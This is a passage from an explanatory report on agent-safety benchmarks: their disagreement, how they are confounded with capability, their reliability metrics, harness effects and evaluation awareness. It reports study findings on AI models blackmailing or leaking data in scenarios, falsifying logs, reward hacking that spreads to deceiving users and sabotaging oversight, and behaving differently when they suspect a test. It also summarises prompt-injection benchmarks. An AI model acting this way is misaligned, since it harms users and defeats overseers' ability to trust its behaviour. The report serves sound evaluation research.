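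One subset of seven of the 18 models (o3-mini, Nova-Lite, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and Mistral-Large) gives a correlation of exactly +1, and a subset of six gives exactly −1. The correlation for all 18 is also imprecise. Leaving out one developer's models can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

Wang and colleagues found much stronger agreement between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, which words forbidden requests to get around a model's safety training. After removing the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict, they found a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when they resampled the developers. This is decent evidence that both tests pick up how readily a model complies with harmful requests.

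The adjusted correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test doesn't show that either test measures safety in general. With the same adjustment, the jailbreak test's correlation was only +0.21 with InjecAgent and −0.11 with R-Judge specificity. The +0.72 also leaves out two models without a valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have included zero.

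### How always answering "unsafe" beats five real models

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so $R = 1$. Its verdicts are right as often as records are unsafe, so $P = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of unsafe records. Substituting gives

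$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. If 90% of a benchmark's records were unsafe, the same program would score 0.95.

Llama-3.1-8B behaves much like this program. It called 96% of the harmless records unsafe, so a business that used it to monitor its agents would get an alarm on nearly every run. Its published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless records, but it missed many of the unsafe ones, so its F1 is about the same, at 0.702.

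Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, clearly separates the two models. On this measure, o3-mini scores 0.76, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.52, and the program would score 0.50.

The choice of metric also affects what R-Judge seems to measure. F1 scores on R-Judge have a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but specificity scores have a correlation of only +0.16. A claim that R-Judge agrees or disagrees with another benchmark is therefore incomplete without the metric.

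### Is a safety score just a capability score?

Capability confounding occurs when a safety score rises or falls because of a model's general capability rather than its safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to measure it in *Safetywashing*. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, weighting the benchmarks so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. They then correlated these capability scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

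| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | +0.79 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
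| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

ETHICS scores correlate with general capability about as closely as the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (about 0.82). Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing".

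A safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety, since more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But a buyer learns little from its scores beyond what a capability score would show. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because scores on a badly made test can also be unrelated to capability.

These models are old, and none of the benchmarks in the table involves the kind of tool use that deployed assistants do. Wang and colleagues repeated part of the exercise with agents. They combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, into a measure of general knowledge. As one would expect, this measure correlated positively with success on 40 customer-service tasks (+0.60), but it correlated negatively with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). Mistral-Large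 chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%.

When Wang and colleagues expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and the intervals around both figures include zero, so these results don't show that knowledgeable models are more dangerous. There is stronger evidence that the correlations of +0.60 and −0.44 differ from each other. On the 20 models with both results, the difference is about 1.0, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.5.

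A capability score can't replace a safety test. Three models with similar knowledge scores got very different safety scores in the fictional scenarios: 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the three safety scores predicted success on the customer-service tasks after adjusting for knowledge. They found no clear relationship, but with so few models they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

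The audit has other limits. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and most of the models are now old. They planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they treat the whole analysis as exploratory. The audit didn't measure harm to real users, so it can show that scores aren't interchangeable but not which ones a buyer should trust.

### An earlier comparison and a doubtful column

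Li and colleagues, who catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks, had already compared 12 newer models on four of them: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. These are the unsafe rates for four of the models (lower is better).

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
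| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Li and colleagues measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models identically and close to 0 if there is no common order. They got 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results and concluded that the rankings were no more alike than random ones.

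This result has two problems. InjecAgent could barely rank these models, because ten of the 11 scored 0%. The AgentDojo scores also look wrong. Both benchmarks test prompt injection, yet three leading models fell for every attack in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% rates to capable agents following every instruction, including planted ones.

Other results make this hard to believe. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which documents a public version of the benchmark, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that attacks that planted instructions in legal work succeeded 9.5% or 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the harness.

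The column may be inverted. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" result, but the Inspect Evals page describes that result both as avoiding the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate. If the second description is correct, GPT-5.4's true attack success rate on AgentDojo would be 0%, which would also be a little surprising because the model fell for 58% to 59% of attacks in the DTap tests.

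The level of agreement depends heavily on the direction of this one column. If tied models share a rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19 with the column as printed and about 0.56 with it reversed. (The first figure is above the paper's 0.10, perhaps because the paper handled ties differently.) A W of 0.56 would be moderate agreement, and Grok 4.20 would be the least safe model on all four benchmarks. Until someone checks the original logs, this comparison is weak evidence that agent-safety benchmarks disagree.

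The paper also found that AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace domains ranked the models very similarly, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 on Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings. This result holds whether higher scores in the column mean better or worse resistance to attack. A model that resists planted instructions in a mailbox also tends to resist them in a bank account, at least when the attack and scoring method are the same.

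### Is there a general trait of trustworthiness?

Even if no two benchmarks agree closely, they might all weakly reflect a common trait. Researchers look for such a trait with factor analysis and related methods, which model scores on many tests in terms of a few underlying quantities. General ability in people is the standard example, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

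Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on their three safety benchmarks and two knowledge tests. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. They then analyzed the models' ranks for shared factors, keeping a factor only if it explained more of the variation than factors from random data of the same size usually do. No factor met that standard, but with only 18 models, the analysis could easily miss a real but modest one.

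*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks that mostly test answers to questions. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. The first of the three runs from strictness about harmful requests to willingness to answer harmless ones. It was almost unrelated to the second, which includes TruthfulQA (a correlation of 0.01), but was related to the third (0.65). These results are more consistent with a few partly connected properties than with one general trait.

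The best evidence for a general trait comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). It measured 37 alignment-related behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that they formed a general factor. The paper suggests that alignment may be as unified as capability. However, it tested all 37 behaviours within one framework, and a shared method can make different properties look related. For instance, if one judge model gave higher scores to a certain tone, models with that tone would score higher on every behaviour.

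*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used a varied set of alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, while randomly shuffled scores usually gave between −0.02 and +0.03. The correlation was therefore above chance but weak, and a buyer who knew a model's rank on one test could predict its rank on another only slightly better than by guessing.

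Training experiments offer a different kind of evidence, because a change that improves a general trait should improve many behaviours together. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the same consistency training methods reliably reduced reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task) and increased sycophancy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking also made it more likely to deceive users about its tools, sabotage oversight and invent facts, but its misalignment score on the paper's main test was 0%. Bad behaviour can therefore spread to some areas without spreading to all of them.

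Scores on different safety benchmarks probably share a common element that is too weak for one benchmark to stand in for the rest. That element may reflect developers' training choices rather than a deep property of the models. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, models with similar knowledge differed in safety depending on who had developed them. A developer that trains hard against one kind of misbehaviour may also train against others, and that alone would produce some positive correlation between scores.

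### Shouldn't different tests disagree?

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that we shouldn't expect the results to agree, because the benchmarks test different skills. A person who reliably refuses to help criminals may still fail to notice a forged email. Wang and colleagues accept this, and say that disagreement doesn't make any of their four benchmarks invalid.

A total score can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single trait. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The five signs need not be correlated, and the total is useful because each one matters for the baby's care.

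This reply holds for AgentHarm and InjecAgent, but it doesn't explain disagreement between tests that are supposed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Within the groups for refusal, bias, and unsafe-content detection, correlations between benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, because a concept such as bias may cover several distinct properties. A buyer who sees only the word "bias" on a results page can't tell which of those properties a developer tested.

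Some tests also seem to measure something other than what their labels indicate. BBQ, a bias test, asks questions such as which of two people at a gym is strong, when the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases.

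Agreement between two benchmarks can depend more on their format than on their subject. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. All of these benchmarks use single questions and answers, so the effect sizes may differ for agents.

The fairest test of agreement between agent benchmarks would compare InjecAgent with AgentDojo, since both measure resistance to planted instructions. Nobody has yet done this convincingly. Wang and colleagues had both scores for only five models. In Li and colleagues' data, the InjecAgent column is full of zeros and the AgentDojo column may be reversed.

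If a total is an index like the Apgar score, its publisher can't swap one component for another without changing what the total means. In the first table, GPT-4.1-nano averages 0.72 across all three scores and Claude-3-Haiku averages 0.66. Without R-Judge, the averages are 0.68 and 0.79, which puts Claude-3-Haiku ahead. Doctors everywhere also use the same list of signs for an Apgar score, whereas each publisher of a trustworthiness total chooses its own components.

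An index also gives little information about behaviour it doesn't include. An excellent record of refusing criminal requests is hardly a reason to expect the bakery owner's assistant to notice a forged invoice. The owner needs a test of planted or forged messages, preferably one that involves payments.

A publisher can safely combine tests whose results agree. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed some of the benchmarks from *Safetywashing* that were not closely tied to capability. Many were barely correlated with each other, but three jailbreak tests were clearly correlated, so the paper averaged them into one score. Averaging also keeps jailbreaks from being counted three times in an equally weighted total.

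The AgentDojo results suggest that combining scores for one behaviour across several domains is easier to defend than combining scores for different behaviours. A single score for resisting planted instructions in banking, travel and office work would lose little information if models really rank similarly in each domain. But the domains share an attack and a scoring method, which may explain part of the agreement. A publisher would need to find the same pattern with different attacks and a different scorer before dropping the separate results.

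## How much do repeated runs and rare failures matter?

An agent that pays an invoice correctly one day can get an identical one wrong the next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and one different word early in a run can lead the agent to open a different file or skip a check. Developers can turn this randomness off in some models, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that results still vary, for example because rounding errors change with the load on the server. If a benchmark runs each scenario only once, readers can't tell whether an agent that passed would pass every time.

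### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If every run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \quad\text{and}\quad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%, while pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

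Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a function that must pass a set of tests. The bakery owner needs pass^k for payments because she can't choose among attempts that way. By the time she sees a transfer to a thief, the assistant has already sent the money.

Both formulas assume that runs are independent and that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth:

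| Agent with a 90% success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every task | 99.999999% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

Real agents fall between the two. If the runs of each task are independent but the tasks differ in difficulty, a benchmark's pass^k is the average of $p_i^k$ over its tasks, where $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$. That average is never lower than the overall success rate raised to the power $k$, so 43% is the worst case for this agent. Runs can also affect one another directly. For example, an assistant that saves a thief's account number in its memory may pay the thief every week.

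### How reliable are agents when researchers repeat the runs?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from a team at Princeton University, measures 15 models on twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and a similar cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
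| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and an overall score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The team tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. The team kept only the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. Besides repeating each task, the team reworded it five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the names of data fields.

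The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and it has risen much more slowly than accuracy. These figures come from three Princeton University pages: the *Provider* page for Google, and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* for OpenAI's models.

| Change of model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability | Outcome consistency |
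|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.83 |

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent ranks fourth in accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on the leaderboard, which has no results yet for the GPT-6 generation.

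The slow rise is partly due to the score counting repeated failure as consistency. Outcome consistency for a task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent gets 0.64 whether it succeeds in 90% of runs or 10%, and a perfect 1 if it always fails. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) ties for the highest outcome consistency.

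OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only slightly more consistent than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, but it appears to have completed many more tasks in every run. Both models' accuracies are multiples of 1/78, which implies three runs of each of the 26 tasks (the paper's protocol specifies five). With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the reported scores imply that GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. Given the accuracies, the number of tasks completed in all three runs must have risen from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19, which is from about half of them to about 70%. That would be substantial progress for a buyer who wants an agent that gets the job right every time, though 26 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

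The simple formula assumes every task has the same 79.5% chance of success, which would give GPT-5.5 a pass^3 of 50%. Its actual pass^3 is around 70% because its failures are concentrated in a few tasks. This helps a buyer who can identify those tasks and keep them away from the agent.

Some weaknesses only show up when the instructions are reworded. Rewording cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA by 31% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 14%. Users often phrase requests differently from a benchmark, so a test with a single wording probably overstates how dependable these agents will be for them.

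GPT-5.5 had a safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench, but it broke at least one rule in five of the 78 runs (6.4%). The score is higher than the share of runs without a violation (93.6%) because it gives less weight to violations that the judge, a language model, considered less serious. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### What does it take to pass an easy exam every time?

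On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark for testing repeated success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes its 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

The main metric is family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on every repeated attempt, which apparently means four attempts at each, or 16 correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%, so it fails about one family in 13, and a single wrong answer is enough to fail a family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misreads the score to mean that the model gets about one easy question in 13 wrong.

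The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The actual average is much higher, so errors cluster in certain families here too. If GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2% to 4% of answers wrong, all within 7.6% of the families, it must miss roughly a quarter to a half of the answers in those families. These errors reflect specific weaknesses more than random slips, and 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark came from misreading pictures.

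Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and the failure would seem absurd to people, so the 92.4% isn't an estimate of how often the model gets ordinary easy questions right. They also limited the exam to single questions without tools, so that the results would reflect the model and not a harness. An assistant that reads a photographed invoice could have the same trouble with pictures, but the exam doesn't measure how often that would lead to a wrong payment.

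### What can a clean record rule out?

Suppose the bakery's assistant catches a forged invoice in every one of 20 test runs. It could still have a considerable failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

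The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 20 clean runs, the assistant might still miss about one forged invoice in seven. A tester would need about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If one run failed, the tester would need about 4,700 runs in total.

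Splitting a benchmark into domains makes the bounds on failure rates much looser. If an agent has 20 clean runs in each of five domains, the bound on its average failure rate across them is 3%. But an agent that failed 13.9% of payments and nothing else would still average only 2.8%. To be 95% confident about all five domains at once, a buyer has to allow for a failure rate of about 21% in each, because any of the five bounds could be wrong.

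For finding rare failures, testing new scenarios is usually more informative than rerunning old ones. Suppose a tester runs ten forged invoices ten times each and sees no failures. If each forgery always produces the same result, the tester has learned about only ten cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent cases would give. The appropriate bound is probably somewhere in between. ShellBench runs each pair of model and harness 900 times, but on only 100 tasks, so a perfect record would support an upper bound of between 0.3% and 3%.

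All of these bounds apply only to situations like those in the test. For example, clean runs on forged emails, however many there are, don't show how often an agent would fail on forged phone calls.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

A low failure rate still produces many failures when many people use the same assistant. At a rate of 0.1%, a million tasks produce 1,000 failures on average, and a customer who hands over 250 tasks a year has a 22% chance of at least one failure. A benchmark with 100 clean runs can't show that the failure rate is as low as 0.1%, since its upper bound of 3% allows up to 30,000 failures in a million tasks.

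Many failures can happen only in particular situations, so it helps to separate exposure (how often those situations come up) from behaviour within them. The expected number of failures is

$$F = N \times e \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $e$ is the share of tasks that contain the dangerous situation and $f$ is the failure rate there. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a forged invoice, and the assistant has caught all 100 of the varied forgeries in a test. Then $f$ is at most about 3%, and a million tasks would lead to at most about 30 payments to thieves.

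That is a thousand times better than the 30,000 from the same number of clean runs on ordinary tasks, which would probably have included no forgeries. So we can learn much more about rare dangers from a benchmark full of traps than from a sample of everyday requests. But the calculation needs $e$, which can only come from records of real use.

The formula gives an average and doesn't show when failures will happen. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so a forgery that works on it once will probably work everywhere. A deployed assistant might therefore go months without a failure and then produce several hundred in a day.

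*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. If an agent fails on 0.1% of tasks and one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic, a catastrophe happens once in a million tasks, and a tester would need about three million runs without one to support that figure. The problem is more extreme in aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Nobody can establish this by testing alone, because it would take three billion hours of test flights without such an error. For an assistant, the practical approach is to limit the damage a failure can do, for example with a cap on payments that the agent can't change.

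That paper also argues that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful to a programmer who reviews its code but unacceptable in a customer-service system where nobody checks its work.

### When the tested system is not the one in use

These bounds apply only to the system that produced the runs. If a company changes the harness, tools, permissions or model, its count of clean runs strictly speaking goes back to zero. The earlier runs are still some evidence about the new system, since much of the behaviour presumably carries over, but they no longer support a bound.

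Changing only the harness can have a very large effect on a score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in the harness of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. It scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness. Princeton researchers found smaller gaps on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in a harness made for the benchmark and 35.6% in a general one (Princeton University, *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)*). With more reasoning effort, it scored 42.2% and 33.3% (Princeton University, *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)*). CORE-Bench Hard has only 45 tasks, so these gaps are seven tasks and four tasks.

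The researchers later ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that the model did drastically better than in the earlier harness, scoring 77.8%, or 95.5% after people corrected the grading. The team declared the benchmark solved. The score from the earlier harness had badly underestimated the model.

These results concern ability, but the harness can affect safety just as clearly when tasks contain attacks, as *HarnessRisk* showed.

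Small faults in a harness can affect scores as much as its design does. While checking their own harness for GAIA, the Princeton team found that the agent failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. They also closed three routes by which the agent could have reached the benchmark's answers. Before these repairs, the scores were partly a result of the harness's faults and leaks.

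Changes to the names and formats of tools are a smaller concern with newer models. When the team made only these changes to the tools for τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15% of its accuracy, GPT-5.5 lost 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost nothing. Adding a tool or permission is a greater concern, because it allows actions that the old system couldn't take. If the bakery's assistant could only draft payments during the test, its clean record doesn't show how often it would send money to a thief once it can make transfers.

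A new version of a model can be better on average but worse in ways that customers rely on. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far more accurate on GAIA than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the order of its steps was less consistent (0.61 against 0.71), which makes its work harder to audit. On τ-bench, its confidence was also less useful for predicting which tasks it had got right. The chance that it was more confident about a random success than about a random failure fell from 67% to 57%, and guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only 14 runs there, so the drop could be luck. If the drop is real, a company that sends low-confidence cases to a person would catch fewer mistakes after the upgrade.

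Companies can rerun the same scenarios after each change, which should reveal large differences in behaviour. Small differences in the rate of rare failures are much harder to detect. A tester would need about 23,500 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. GPT-6 Astra averaged $1.10 a run in ShellBench, so at that price the test would cost roughly $26,000 per version for one kind of failure in one domain.

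## Do agents behave in tests as they do at work?

Extra runs can't fix a test in which the agent behaves differently than it does at work. Suppose the bakery's assistant opens a simulated mailbox, finds the forged email from the mill and reasons that somebody is probably checking whether it falls for fraud. It then compares the sender's address letter by letter. In the owner's real mailbox, where nothing suggests a test, it may skip that check and pay the thief. A test can also make the assistant look less careful than it is. If the assistant guesses that the test is about following instructions promptly, it may pay a forged invoice that it would have queried in real use.

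Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. How much it threatens external validity depends on how it changes the model's behavior.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* separates whether a model thinks it is in a test from whether it behaves there as it would in deployment. Applied to the bakery, the combinations look like this:

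| | Same behaviour as at work | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the test for real work | Checks the invoice as it always does | Checks with a simulated owner who always reads the question, which the real owner doesn't |
| Suspects a test | Notes the suspicion, then checks the invoice as it always does | Checks the invoice only because someone may be grading it |

A score is misleading only in the cases in the right-hand column, and half of those cases do not involve awareness. In the framework's example, a model designs a company's security systems in a completely convincing test, but the company will use it in a different setting.

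Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may say when it suspects a test, but should act as if the consequences may be real. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same whether or not the model suspects a test. Such a model's scores could be accurate even if it recognised every test.

More awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour in tests, either. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) tracked OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training aimed purely at capability. The share of alignment tests that o3 identified as tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of those tests, the rate of misbehaviour stayed about the same or increased.

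### How do researchers detect suspicion?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the easiest way to check whether they suspect a test is to search that text for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used this method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In their scenarios, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. A language model scanned the transcripts, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

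Counting the cases in which a model voices suspicion requires a rule, because the software that runs the scenarios can respond to suspicion by returning to an earlier point and trying another approach. The model may therefore voice suspicion in only some branches of a case. Souly and colleagues keep separate figures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches.

A bigger problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested and act on that suspicion without writing it down. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent records values above a permitted limit and is pressured to falsify the log. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped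 writing such thoughts down. They also found that it used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, which a search for "test" would miss.

Testers can instead ask the model directly. Souly and colleagues showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They also loaded a single transcript as if the model had just produced it and asked whether it was an evaluation. *WARP* (2026) asked six leading models a similar question about runs from four prompt-injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On every benchmark, the models classified more than half of the runs as evaluations.

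Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures whether it can spot a test once someone raises the possibility, but gives little evidence of whether it would have wondered by itself. The same question also has to be asked about real work, because a model that labels everything an evaluation would identify every test correctly, just as the program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe case in R-Judge.

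The remaining method is to look inside the model. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether some state, such as suspicion of a test, is present. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes because most of the open-weight models it examined almost never mentioned a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review from June 2026, says that Claude Mythos showed evaluation-aware behaviour with no trace of it in its written reasoning. Internal readouts can detect what the other methods miss, but somebody has to interpret them, and for closed models usually only the developer has access to them.

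### Is it 43% or 96%?

Two very different figures are in circulation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. One of them, 43%, comes from Anthropic's own audit, as cheema reports. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or above, which requires readouts linking the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The same measure gave 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

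*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility is a much lower bar than acting on it.

| Share | System | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts where readouts tie suspicion to a choice |
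| 96% | Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Cases where the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation |
| 12.7–17.1% | Opus 4.5, pre-release | Cases where the model mentioned a possible test |
| Over 50% | Six models in *WARP* | Runs the models called evaluations when asked |
| About 0.01% | A model in OpenAI's internal coding traffic | Conversations with confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight |

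So both Mythos figures can be right. The difference between them doesn't show that the model notices the test but ignores it 53% of the time, because the scenarios, versions and definitions all differ. The rise from Opus 4.5's 17.1% to 96% doesn't establish a trend either, although evaluation awareness is probably higher in newer models. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that OpenAI has seen more of it in each new generation of its models.

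The last row suggests how different most safety tests look to a model compared with ordinary work. It is only a rough baseline, because it covers an older model and Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted a broader kind of reasoning than suspicion of being tested.

None of these figures shows whether awareness makes a model look safer or less safe. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

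### OpenAI's comparison of tests and production

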